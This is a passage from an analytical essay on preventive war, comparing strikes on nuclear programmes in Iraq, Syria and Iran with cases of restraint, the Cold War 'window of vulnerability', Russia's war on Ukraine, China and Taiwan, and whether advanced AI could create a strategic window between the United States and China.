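If the rival attacks once it thinks the programme is more likely than not to be in the second stage, it will attack after four years of silence. There will then be a 48 per cent chance that the programme is still in the first stage. Bas and Coe call an attack on a first-stage programme a "mistaken war". A larger expected shift in power makes the rival less patient, so mistaken wars become more likely.

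Better monitoring makes attacks on nuclear programmes less likely, but it does not always prevent a state from getting the bomb. An impatient rival may decide to wait after a reassuring report, and the programme may succeed before the next report arrives. Sabotage can have a similar effect if it slows the programme and leads the rival to put off an attack for too long.

Bas and Coe tested the theory on 22 episodes. They counted a programme as nearing success if, according to intelligence estimates, it could produce a bomb within four years. They report that a programme's progress and intelligence about that progress explain most of the outcomes. Sobek, Foster and Robison also found that the risk of conflict grew as states got closer to acquiring nuclear weapons.

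Israel's two surprise raids fit the theory less well. Bas and Coe classify Iraq before 1981 and Syria before 2007 as not close to success, because neither had finished building a suitable reactor. Israel wanted to attack before the reactors started up, because bombing a working reactor could spread radioactive material over a wide area. That deadline came years before either country could have had a weapon.

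### Six decisions compared

The table compares four attacks with two cases in which the United States held back.

| Case | Shift the other side expected | Retaliation it feared | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Several Iraqi bombs within years | Limited, because Iraq was already fighting Iran | Disputed |
| Iraq, 2003 | An Iraqi bomb by the end of the decade | Chemical or biological attacks on troops | None, because Iraq had no active programme |
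| Syria, 2007 | Plutonium from a nearly finished reactor | Missile attacks or a wider war | Syria did not rebuild the reactor |
| Iran, June 2025 | Enough material for nine or ten bombs, after more processing | Missile attacks and disruption of oil shipping | One to two years, by the Pentagon's estimate soon afterwards |
| China, 1963–64 | A first Chinese bomb, but no early means of hitting the United States | War in Asia | An attack might have bought a few years |
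| North Korea, 1994 | Growth from perhaps one or two bombs to about half a dozen | A second Korean war, with heavy shelling of Seoul | A deal froze plutonium production for about eight years |

### Did the 1981 raid speed up Iraq's programme?

Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osiraq reactor, near Baghdad, in June 1981. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspection body, monitored it. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, argued that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several nuclear bombs and destroyed Israel. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, and Iraq did not go to war in response.

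The raid removed Iraq's most obvious source of plutonium, but it may have made Saddam more determined to get a bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, whose work Bas and Coe use for this period, argued in 2011 that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the raid. In her account, the attack led Iraq to start one in secret, although it had to use a slower and more difficult method.

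Iraq's later progress supports her argument. Iraq turned to enriching uranium in facilities that were easier to hide than a reactor. Fuhrmann writes that some Iraqi nuclear sites survived the bombing of 1991 partly because the United States did not know where they were or that they existed. Bas and Coe accept the common view that Iraq would have acquired nuclear weapons if the Gulf War had not interrupted its programme.

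The evidence that the raid on Osiraq increased Iraq's effort to build a bomb is stronger than the evidence that it shortened the time Iraq needed. Saddam had shown an interest in nuclear weapons before 1981, and his war with Iran gave him another reason to want them. If Osiraq had survived, he might have used it to get plutonium sooner.

A raid can delay a bomb yet make one more likely in the end. Suppose a state has a 50 per cent chance of committing to a weapons programme, which would succeed in 6 years. A raid raises that chance to 90 per cent, but success now takes 12 years. The attacker is safer between years 6 and 12 and in greater danger after that. Whether the raid was worthwhile depends on what the attacker can do with the extra time.

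### Syria in 2007 and Iraq in 2003

Syria was building a reactor at al Kibar with North Korean help. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor, but much less confident that Syria had a weapons programme. Bush thought the bombing would be easy but would cause "severe blowback", so he refused. Israel then bombed the site. The two governments had similar evidence, but a Syrian nuclear weapon would have threatened Israel much more directly.

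Israel did not publicly acknowledge the raid for more than a decade, which made it easier for Syria to avoid retaliating. Syria bulldozed the site and did not rebuild. Its civil war began less than four years later, so it is hard to know how long the raid alone would have stopped Syria from trying again.

In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over a nuclear programme that Iraq had ended in 1991. Most American intelligence agencies had concluded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear work, though the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. IAEA inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no sign of a revived programme.

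Bas and Coe's idea of a mistaken war fits the American error about Iraq's weapons, but not the government's response to the inspectors' reports. In their model, evidence that a programme has made little progress gives the rival a reason to wait. The Bush administration distrusted Iraq too much to accept such evidence. Debs and Monteiro treat the war as an example of a state attacking on suspicion, but the administration also wanted to remove Saddam, which makes the war a less clear case of window-jumping than Israel's raids.

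### Iran since June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the attack nine days later. Iran had a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. In March, American intelligence had reported that Iran was not building a bomb. The attackers were therefore responding to the possibility that Iran could soon build one rather than to a known decision to do so.

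The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*), but nobody outside Iran has been able to confirm what happened to the enriched uranium. Jakes (2026), in *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran's Nuclear Program. Here's Where That Stands*, gives the IAEA's estimate of the stockpile as about 970 pounds (440 kilograms), enough for nine or ten bombs after a few weeks of processing. The officials and experts she cites think the fighting may have slowed Iran's programme but has not stopped it.

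The bombing also made the programme harder to monitor. On 12 June 2025 Iran had told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began first. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. In Bas and Coe's model, this kind of lack of information can make a rival suspicious enough to attack again.

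The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan, 2026) lists destroying Iran's ballistic missile capabilities and ensuring that it could never have a nuclear weapon among President Trump's aims. American officials also spoke of changing the regime. Iran was unusually weak after the first war, renewed international sanctions and mass protests. A window of opportunity may therefore have motivated the second attack as much as fear of an Iranian bomb did.

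Iran retaliated much more heavily than Iraq or Syria had. It fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases and allies across the region, and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for the world's oil. Fuhrmann had identified this danger years earlier, when Barack Obama was president. Ben Ari (2026) reports in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* that by the end of August the war was draining American military stocks and Iran was still disrupting the strait.

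Force has not yet produced a lasting settlement. In June 2026 the United States and Iran agreed a memorandum that called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The ceasefire collapsed in July. That month American intelligence analysts judged that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026).

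By November the two sides were negotiating again, but Iran refused to send its enriched uranium abroad. It also told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the United States was threatening to attack, according to the Associated Press report *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The threats give Iran a reason to keep inspectors out, and without inspections it is harder for the United States to rule out a secret programme.

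The Pentagon's estimate of a one-to-two-year delay may have accurately reflected the damage to Iran's plants. But the attackers went back to war after eight months, so the delay did not give them the security they wanted. It is too early to know whether the attacks will make Iran more determined to build a bomb.

### Why the United States held back

President John F. Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb and seriously considered attacking China's programme. Fuhrmann describes options that included tactical nuclear weapons and sabotage by agents from Taiwan. American intelligence could see that China was building a test site, but it was wrong about the material China would use in its first bomb. This left some doubt about whether an attack would hit all the important plants.

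A State Department study argued that a Chinese bomb would do little to change the balance of power, because the United States would remain far stronger. It also argued that an attack would only delay China's programme. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. China carried out its first test the following month.

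The United States came closer to war in 1994. North Korea had announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty after inspectors found irregularities at its plants. It then began removing reactor fuel that could have provided plutonium for several bombs. William Perry, the American defence secretary, later said the government was "prepared to risk a war to stop it".

American intelligence agencies thought North Korea might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs, so an attack could have come too late to keep it from becoming a nuclear power. An attack could also have started a war in which North Korean artillery shelled Seoul, so North Korea could retaliate powerfully even if it had no usable nuclear weapon.

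The crisis ended in a deal, the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors. In a later paper, Bas and Coe argue that such deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, but the threat of an immediate attack helps to enforce it. The Agreed Framework fits the pattern of a late deal. It broke down in 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

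### Who attacks whom

In all four attacks, the attackers had nuclear weapons and the target had none, though Israel has never officially confirmed its arsenal. The attackers also had much stronger air forces and a history of conflict with the target. The United States had the same advantages over China and North Korea, and had fought both in the Korean War, but it did not attack their nuclear programmes. Past hostility and military superiority may therefore be common conditions for an attack, but they are not enough to cause one.

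The size of the expected war may explain more of the difference. Israel could hope to destroy one reactor in Iraq or Syria and stop there, but the United States could not expect a war with China or North Korea to stay small. Iran is the hardest case for this explanation, because it was attacked despite having several nuclear sites and many missiles. But Iran was weaker by June 2025, after Israel had badly damaged its ally Hezbollah and some of Iran's air defences. Fear of retaliation seems to depend on how strong the target's forces are at the time, which could help explain why Israel and the United States discussed attacking Iran for years before they did so.

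No state has made a surprise attack to disarm a rival known to be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War, long after most governments believed that Israel had the bomb. But American aircraft were already bombing Iraq, and the missiles came too late to prevent a shift in power. In 1969, five years after China tested its first bomb, the Soviet Union seriously considered attacking Chinese nuclear facilities but did not.

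This record suggests that the threat of nuclear retaliation strongly deters preventive attack, though there have been few chances to test this. It also suggests why a programme may be in most danger shortly before it succeeds, since an attack becomes much riskier once the target has a usable bomb. The raids on Iraq and Syria are therefore poor precedents for attacks on AI facilities in nuclear-armed states.

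## The argument for striking now, premise by premise

A government that considers attacking before it grows weaker has to believe several things at once. Its reasoning rests on five premises:

1. Power is shifting towards the rival and will not shift back.
2. The rival will attack or coerce it after the shift.
3. It can win a war now at a bearable cost.
4. No cheaper remedy would protect it.
5. Its leaders can act on this reasoning, and will.

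The argument can fail at any of its five premises. A government 80 per cent sure of each, with independent grounds for each, would be only about 33 per cent sure of all five. It might still attack, because even a moderate chance of a terrible war later can outweigh the harm of a small war now.

### Is power really shifting?

The American "window of vulnerability" scare shows how hard it can be to tell whether power is shifting. In 1974 the Soviet Union began deploying missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target. It was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force, while the United States had stopped at about 2,200.

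An attacker whose missiles carry one warhead each must use at least one missile for every missile it destroys. Multiple warheads made this ratio look much better for the attacker. By a common American estimate of the late 1970s, the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 per cent of America's land-based missiles by firing only 210 of its own 1,400. Those 210 missiles, with ten warheads each, could send two warheads at every American silo.

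Paul Nitze, who had drafted NSC-68 in 1950, set out the danger in a January 1976 article. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of a biography, describes the choice he feared a president would face after a Soviet strike on the silos. The president could surrender, or he could fire submarine missiles at Soviet cities, which the Soviets would already have evacuated, and lose American cities in return. Surrender was very unlikely, but Nitze feared that the mere possibility would encourage Soviet leaders to take greater risks in every crisis.

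That July Nitze told Jimmy Carter, then running for president, that by the mid-1980s American retaliation might kill only 4.5 per cent of the Soviet population. Carter's other advisers objected that this was a worst case based on doubtful assumptions about Soviet civil defence and American targeting. Later that year Nitze joined "Team B", a group of outside experts whom the CIA's director had asked to reassess the intelligence on Soviet forces. Their alarming conclusions influenced later official estimates.

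The estimates depended heavily on how accurately Soviet missiles could hit a silo. Analysts measure accuracy by the radius of the circle in which half the warheads land. If that radius is C metres, and a warhead destroys any silo within 300 metres of where it explodes, its chance of destroying the silo it aims at is

1 − 0.5^((300/C)²)

The table shows the results of this formula for an attack with two warheads on each of 1,000 silos, assuming every warhead works. The 300 metres is invented. The accuracies come from American estimates and Soviet records.

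| Soviet missiles | Half the warheads land within | Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | Silos that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First deployed in the mid-1970s, American estimate | 470 m | 25% | About 570 |
| The same missiles, Soviet records | 700 m | 12% | About 780 |
| Improved versions tested from 1977, American estimate | 250 m | 63% | About 140 |
| The same missiles, Soviet records | 400 m | 32% | About 460 |

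An error of 150 metres could therefore decide whether the United States kept a few of its land-based missiles or nearly half of them.

The Soviet figures come from the papers of an official who advised the Communist Party's leadership on the defence industry. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used the figures to recalculate what Soviet missiles could have done. He concluded that American intelligence had credited the Soviet Union with an ability to destroy silos that it did not reach until ten years later, in 1991, and then only barely.

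American intelligence also misjudged Soviet intentions. It predicted in the early 1980s that the Soviet land-based force would grow to about 10,000 warheads by 1988, but Soviet planners had long intended to stop at about 6,500. They spent heavily on stronger silos, mobile missiles and electronics that could survive a nuclear attack, and they abandoned plans for a guided warhead that would have greatly improved accuracy. Podvig sees this as preparation for retaliation rather than for a first strike, and attributes much of the build-up to the inertia of the Soviet arms industry.

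### A shift that mattered less than it seemed

Even accurate missiles would not have given the Soviet Union a good reason to attack. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), chaired by Brent Scowcroft, accepted that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American silos. But it pointed out that the Soviets would also have to destroy American bombers on the ground, and could not do both by surprise.

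Missiles from Soviet submarines near the American coast would arrive much sooner than missiles from Soviet territory. If the Soviets launched both at once, they would hit American bomber bases more than a quarter of an hour before they hit the missile silos, which would give the president time to fire the land-based missiles. If they delayed the submarine missiles so that all the missiles arrived together, most of the bombers on alert would have time to take off. American submarines at sea would survive in either case.

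The commission recommended putting 100 new MX missiles in existing silos, which would have made no sense if the silos' vulnerability had been an emergency. President Reagan endorsed the plan that month, although he had come to office warning of a decade of supreme danger. The commission did share a milder version of Nitze's concern, that the Soviet Union might take more risks in a crisis if it alone could destroy the other side's silos and command bunkers. It wanted the MX partly to give the United States the same ability.

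The scare was one of several. NSC-68 had named 1954 as the year of greatest danger, and around 1960 many Americans feared a "missile gap" when the United States was ahead. *National Security Panics* groups the missile gap and the window of vulnerability with the fear of Iraqi weapons in 2003. In a chapter of *Improbable Dangers* on such "periods of peril", Robert Johnson calls the window of vulnerability a myth. He uses psychology and domestic politics to explain why Americans exaggerated threats.

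Governments can also overlook a real decline. While Americans worried about Soviet missiles, the Soviet economy was falling behind. Trachtenberg writes in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* that Soviet leaders took some time to realise how deep the problem was. If they had understood it in 1975, the decline would have given them a stronger reason to act early than the imagined missile advantage did.

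These cases support Van Evera's view that leaders perceive windows far more often than windows exist. He partly blames secrecy, because states that can't see each other's weapons programmes respond late, which lets one side pull ahead for a time. But his list of unreal windows combines cases where leaders misjudged the trend in power with cases where they overestimated their chance of winning. He counts Germany's window in 1914 as unreal, although Russia's army and railways were improving much as German generals thought. Germany's larger mistake was to think it could win the war. Van Evera describes the windows behind failed preventive wars as "nonexistent or too small to exploit with success", and only the nonexistent ones show that leaders were wrong about the trend.

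### Will the rival attack or coerce later?

A state can correctly see that its rival is growing stronger but misjudge what the rival will do with that strength. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is a hard case, because Russia was far stronger than Ukraine and had nuclear weapons, yet its president justified the war as a response to a growing danger.

In his speech on the morning of the invasion of Ukraine, Vladimir Putin recalled that the Soviet Union had tried to avoid provoking Germany before June 1941 and had suffered heavily for it. He said that a clash with hostile forces in Ukraine was only a matter of time and that they were waiting for a convenient moment. He was claiming that war was coming and that Russia would fight it on worse terms if it waited.

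Some of the changes he complained of were real. NATO had declared in 2008 that Ukraine would one day become a member. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Western countries trained and armed Ukrainian troops, and by 2021 Ukraine had a much better army. Russia was also losing influence inside Ukraine. In February 2021 Ukraine's government took three pro-Russian television channels off the air and imposed sanctions on Viktor Medvedchuk, the politician closest to Putin.

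The political scientist John Mearsheimer argues that Russia attacked mainly to stop Ukraine from becoming a Western stronghold on its border. Robert Person and Michael McFaul reply, in *What Putin Fears Most* (2022), that Putin feared a successful democracy in Ukraine, because it might encourage Russians to want one. Both explanations involve a fear of Ukraine moving closer to the West, but a promise to keep Ukraine out of NATO would have addressed only the fear Mearsheimer describes.

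Russia probably did not face a military deadline. Nine days before the invasion, Germany's chancellor, Olaf Scholz, said in Moscow that Ukrainian membership of NATO was not on the agenda. When Finland joined NATO in 2023, more than doubling the alliance's land border with Russia, Russia did not attack it and even moved troops from the Finnish border to Ukraine. The comparison is imperfect because Russia had few troops to spare by then, but it suggests that Russia feared losing Ukraine more than it feared an attack by NATO.

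Putin had other reasons to want Ukraine. In a July 2021 essay he argued that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and in September 2022 Russia claimed to annex four Ukrainian regions. A government that only wanted a neutral buffer would have had less reason to annex them. Putin's warning of a later war, like Hitler's speeches to his generals, is better evidence of what he thought would persuade his audience than of his motives.

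Russia and Ukraine had a commitment problem, because each had good reason to distrust the other. Ukraine had adopted neutrality by law in 2010 and dropped it in December 2014, so Russia could doubt that a new promise of neutrality would last. Ukraine dropped it because Russia had taken Crimea, despite having promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders.

Like Germany before 1914, Russia had done much to cause what it feared. Only a minority of Ukrainians favoured joining NATO before 2014, and a large majority did after the invasion.

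### Can the state win at a bearable cost?

Russian commanders seem to have expected to take Kyiv within days. Instead, the war went on for years, Western countries sent Ukraine huge amounts of weapons and money, and Sweden followed Finland into NATO in 2024. Russia had compared its own strength mostly with Ukraine's and underestimated how strongly other states would respond.

Van Evera argues that a state that strikes first usually suffers politically, because the attack frightens neutral countries into opposing it and rouses the victim's population. When Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt in 1956, they won on the battlefield but had to withdraw, largely because the United States opposed them. North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 brought an American army into the war.

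The preventive wars that Van Evera counts as successes mostly avoided this problem. When Japan attacked Russia in 1904, it had an alliance that obliged Britain to fight if another power joined Russia. He also counts the American war against Iraq in 1991, when most of the world sided with the attacker. The failures he lists include France's wars of 1792 and 1870 and the American war of 1812. He does not explain how he weighed the gains and losses of each war, so his lists are more useful as a warning about preventive war than as a measure of how often it succeeds.

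Nuclear weapons make the premise much harder to satisfy. Suppose a rival has 300 nuclear weapons that could reach the attacker, and a surprise attack has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. About 15 would survive on average, and the chance that none survived would be about one in five million. Even if the chance of destroying each weapon were 99 per cent, the attacker would have only about a 5 per cent chance of escaping retaliation. These figures assume that each weapon's survival is independent of the others'. If a single failure, for instance in the command system, could disable all of them, the attacker's odds would be better, but it would risk losing its cities if it could not bring about that failure. The formal model implies that a war this costly makes sense only for a state that fears something worse than losing everything in dispute.

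### Is there a cheaper remedy?

Declining states usually have several alternatives to war, and they can combine them. An alliance is often the quickest, because a treaty can add to a state's strength in a day. Britain, which was losing ground to Germany and the United States around 1900, allied with Japan in 1902 and settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. These agreements let it bring warships home from distant stations, but they also made Germany feel surrounded.

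Rearmament has a similar drawback. The United States responded to the window of vulnerability by building the MX missile, new bombers and a more accurate submarine missile, and by starting research on missile defence. The Soviet Union knew roughly when the new weapons would arrive, so if it had held a usable advantage, it would have known roughly how long it had left to use it.

A state can also retrench, or cut its commitments to fit its resources. *Graceful Decline?* (2011), by Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent, examines 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in rank. Between 11 and 15 of the declining powers retrenched, depending on how strictly one counts. Of the 15 that may have retrenched, 6 regained their former rank. The study is good evidence that great powers do not usually respond to decline by going to war.

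MacDonald and Parent's finding is weaker evidence that retrenchment would have worked for the states that chose war. Britain could leave the Caribbean to the United States because it did not expect an American attack and could do without most of what it had there. Germany in 1914 would have had to give up influence over its only reliable ally, and Japan in 1941 would have had to leave China. A state with commitments it can spare is in less danger to begin with, which may explain part of the success they found.

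Agreements can also freeze the balance of power so that neither side has to fear the future. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed the battleship strength of the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. It held for 14 years because battleships take years to build and are hard to hide, so each country would have had plenty of warning if another cheated. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Japan began a secret naval build-up the following year.

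An arms agreement can make matters worse if it limits the wrong thing. In the 1970s, American and Soviet negotiators limited missile launchers because satellites could count them. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces noted that this encouraged both sides to build large missiles with many warheads, the weapons that made silos look vulnerable. It proposed small missiles with one warhead each, because an attacker would gain little by using one warhead to destroy another.

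In most of these cases the alternatives only had to make the future safer than a war would, not restore the old balance. Advocates of preventive war often compare an attack with doing nothing, which makes the attack look better than it would beside a serious effort to rearm, find allies and negotiate.

### Can leaders act on the argument?

A leader who accepts the case for war still has to persuade other people to fight. Randall Schweller argued in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) that democracies do not wage preventive war against rising great powers. He expected a declining democracy to accommodate a democratic rival and to build alliances against an authoritarian one. Voters risk their lives and pay taxes for a war, so on this view they are unlikely to support one against a danger that has not yet appeared.

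Jack Levy is more sceptical. He and Joseph Gochal argued in 2001 that Israel, a democracy, had strong preventive motives when it attacked Egypt in 1956, and in *Preventive War and Democratic Politics* (2008) he questioned whether democratic institutions rule out such wars. The attacks on Iraq in 1981 and 2003 and on Iran in 2025 support his view. They do not quite refute Schweller, because the targets were much weaker than the attackers and none was a great power. Democracy seems to restrain leaders less when they can promise a quick war or carry out an air raid before the public has debated it.

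Moral beliefs may restrain leaders as well. Scott Silverstone argues in *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007) that many Americans in the early Cold War thought preventive war was wrong, and that this belief limited what Truman and Eisenhower could consider. By 2003 the belief had weakened enough for an American government to defend preventive war openly. The change suggests that such a norm can restrain leaders, but that a government can't count on its rival to keep observing it.

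Short time horizons may be a more common restraint. In *Over the Horizon* (2017), David Edelstein argues that declining states often cooperate with rivals whose growth should worry them because trade and diplomatic help bring benefits now, while the threat is distant and the rival's future aims are uncertain. Leaders therefore put off confronting the rival. By the time its aims are clear, it may be too strong to attack safely.

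Political incentives also favor waiting. A leader who starts a preventive war is blamed for its deaths, and nobody can observe the later war it prevented. If he waits, his successor may have to deal with the danger. Waiting can become less attractive if a crisis brings the threat closer, or if the leader expects to stay in power long enough to face it. A dictator who rules for life may care more about the distant future than an elected president does, but he may also hear less criticism of a bad plan.

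### Does China have a closing window over Taiwan?

All five premises bear on the claim that China is a "peaking power", one that has risen for a long time and now expects to slow down before it gets what it wants. The American Interest's *Danger* (2018) set out the general idea that such a state may become rash as its opportunity closes. Hal Brands and Michael Beckley applied it to China in *Danger Zone* (2022), citing slower growth, an ageing population and increasingly hostile neighbours. They thought China might attack Taiwan in the 2020s, while its new weapons were ready and the United States was still replacing old ships and aircraft. Their historical models include Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941.

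Whether China's power appears to have peaked depends on the measure. In dollars, its economy fell from about three-quarters the size of America's in 2021 to less than two-thirds in 2024, though exchange rates and American inflation explain part of the change. Its population has been shrinking since 2022. But its navy and missile forces have kept growing, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030, up from about 600 in 2024. Oriana Skylar Mastro and Derek Scissors argued in *China Hasn't Reached the Peak of Its Power* (2022) that China's military position would keep improving for years. If they are right, Chinese leaders have less reason to hurry, because economic weakness would take a long time to reduce the forces they could use against Taiwan.

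Rearmament by the United States and its allies could still create a short-term window. *Confronting Another Axis* warned in May 2024 that the danger might be greatest in the next one to three years because new weapons were on the way. More than two and a half years have since passed without a war over Taiwan, but this is only weak evidence against the warning. Even if the risk of war had been 10 per cent a year, the chance of peace lasting that long would have been more than three-quarters.

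Beijing's fear of permanent separation from Taiwan resembles Russia's fear of losing Ukraine. Most people in Taiwan now describe themselves as Taiwanese only, and very few as Chinese only. Since Taiwan is not going to attack China, this trend gives China a fading opportunity rather than a growing exposure to attack. But parties that want better relations with Beijing won control of Taiwan's legislature in 2024, and the next presidential election is due in January 2028. Christensen found in 2001 that similar developments made Chinese elites more willing to wait.

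China would find it very hard to win a war without heavy losses. It would have to land an army across a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and it might have to fight the United States and Japan. Its high command is also in turmoil. In October 2025 the Communist Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, one of the two generals who ranked just below Xi Jinping in the military leadership. In January 2026 the government announced an investigation of the other, Zhang Youxia. The purges may leave Xi with fewer commanders able to run a complex invasion, but also fewer who would tell him that it might fail.

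China has less dangerous options than invasion. It can keep up military and economic pressure, try to win over Taiwanese politicians, or bargain with Washington over arms sales. It could also blockade Taiwan without landing troops, though that would carry some of the risks of war. These options are slow, so they appeal less to a leader who thinks time is against him. Xi turned 73 in 2026 and faces no election, so his age may push him to settle the matter himself, even if the balance of power is not shifting against China.

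People often treat 2027 as the year when the window closes. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who commanded American forces in the region, told senators that the threat to Taiwan could materialize within six years. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2023 that Xi had told his armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, but added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade. According to American officials, Xi told President Biden later that year that China had no plan to attack in 2027.

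China's target of having its forces ready by 2027 marks the start of an opportunity. Window theory predicts an attack only if China's leaders also expect that opportunity to end, and the target does not show that they do. If their forces will be even stronger in 2030, the target gives them a reason to wait until at least 2027 but no reason to attack then.

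## Whether advanced AI would open a window

One country's economy or army usually takes years or decades to overtake another's, but a breakthrough in artificial intelligence (AI) might shift power much faster. The debate is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. American companies lead the field, and China is their closest rival.

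Suppose the United States is about to gain a large military advantage from AI. China is then the declining state, even if its own AI keeps improving. It has a window of vulnerability, because it will be easier to coerce next year than it is now. The United States has no window while its lead is growing, because waiting improves its position.

Once the American lead peaks and China starts to catch up, the United States, rather than China, would have a window of opportunity to exploit its advantage or to stop China from matching it. The defence analyst Karl Mueller makes this point in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND. He thinks a preventive attack could appeal to a state that had already developed AGI and wanted to keep its lead.

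Both governments could also believe they were declining, as Prussia and France did in 1870. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, so rivals are likely to judge the balance differently. An American official might worry about how quickly Chinese models are improving, while a Chinese official worries about the size of American data centres.

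### How large the shift could be

Some writers expect advanced AI to give the leading state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine". In this view, AI takes over the research that improves AI, so a small lead keeps growing. The leader then uses its AI to design and mass-produce new weapons, such as drone swarms, cyberweapons and missile defences, until it can disarm its rivals at little risk to itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the paper, wrote in 2024 that a lead of a few months could be decisive.

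The doctrine assumes that the leading state can control its superintelligence. If it could not, China would be no safer, and an American promise of restraint would be worth little because the United States would not be making the decisions.

In the formal model of preventive war, a very costly war is justified only if the state would otherwise suffer a loss worse than giving up everything in dispute. A rival's decisive strategic advantage would cause such a loss. If advanced AI would not give the rival that advantage, the case for attacking a nuclear-armed rival over AI is much weaker.

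James Fearon, whose 1995 article set out the commitment problem, doubts that AI would give any state such an advantage. In his chapter of the RAND collection, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, he argues that to gain one, a state would have to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a single attack or build a nearly perfect defence against them.

To disarm a rival, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation against the real target. AI could improve simulations of the attack, but the attacker would have no realistic trials to check them against.

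A simple example shows why testing matters. Suppose an attack has 5,000 steps and fails if any one of them fails.

| Chance that each step works | Chance that the whole attack works |
|---|---|
| 99.999% | 95% |
| 99.99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | Less than 1% |

Real plans include spares, so one fault would rarely ruin the attack. But a planner who could not tell whether the parts fail once in 1,000 times or once in 100,000 would not know whether the attack was almost sure to fail or almost sure to succeed.

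The rival can also make an attack harder by building decoys, moving its weapons at random and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. Even a superintelligent AI could not predict movements that a general decided by a private coin toss, because it would have no way to get the information it needed. A cyberattack might disable the rival's command system for a while, but the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

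Missile defence has similar problems. A rival could overwhelm it with decoys and with missiles that change course in flight, or avoid it by smuggling small bombs into cities or releasing underwater drones near ports. Fearon notes that Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because it worries about American missile defences.

If Fearon is right, even enormous economic growth would not let one nuclear power conquer another. North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction won by the side willing to run the greater risk. A state that led in AI would therefore struggle to coerce a rival that cared more about the issue.

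Fearon's argument gives a cautious leader good reason never to trust a plan for a disarming strike. It is less reassuring about the years when a rival is still adapting. If AI made submarines much easier to find within a year, the rival might need several years to build decoys or other delivery systems, and would be more vulnerable until then. Fearon accepts that such an arms race would be dangerous, but he thinks a premeditated first strike would still be unlikely. He also has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he considers that power fanciful.

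AI could open a smaller window without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces in the Western Pacific at the start of a war over Taiwan, or help another state seize marginal territory. He guesses that AI would favour defenders overall, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance. But Germany went to war in 1914 over a far smaller shift in power than the one the dominance doctrine predicts, so a modest advantage in a war over Taiwan could matter if leaders thought it would soon disappear.

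### How fast power could shift

In the bargaining models, a sudden shift in power is usually harder to settle peacefully than a slow one. But those models concern the power of states, which may change much more slowly than AI does. Fearon points out that factories still have to build a drone swarm, however brilliant its design, and that the armed forces then have to learn to use it. Mueller expects AGI to take more than a few years to spread through major economies and militaries after it arrives. Cyberweapons could be an exception, because a state can copy software without building a factory.

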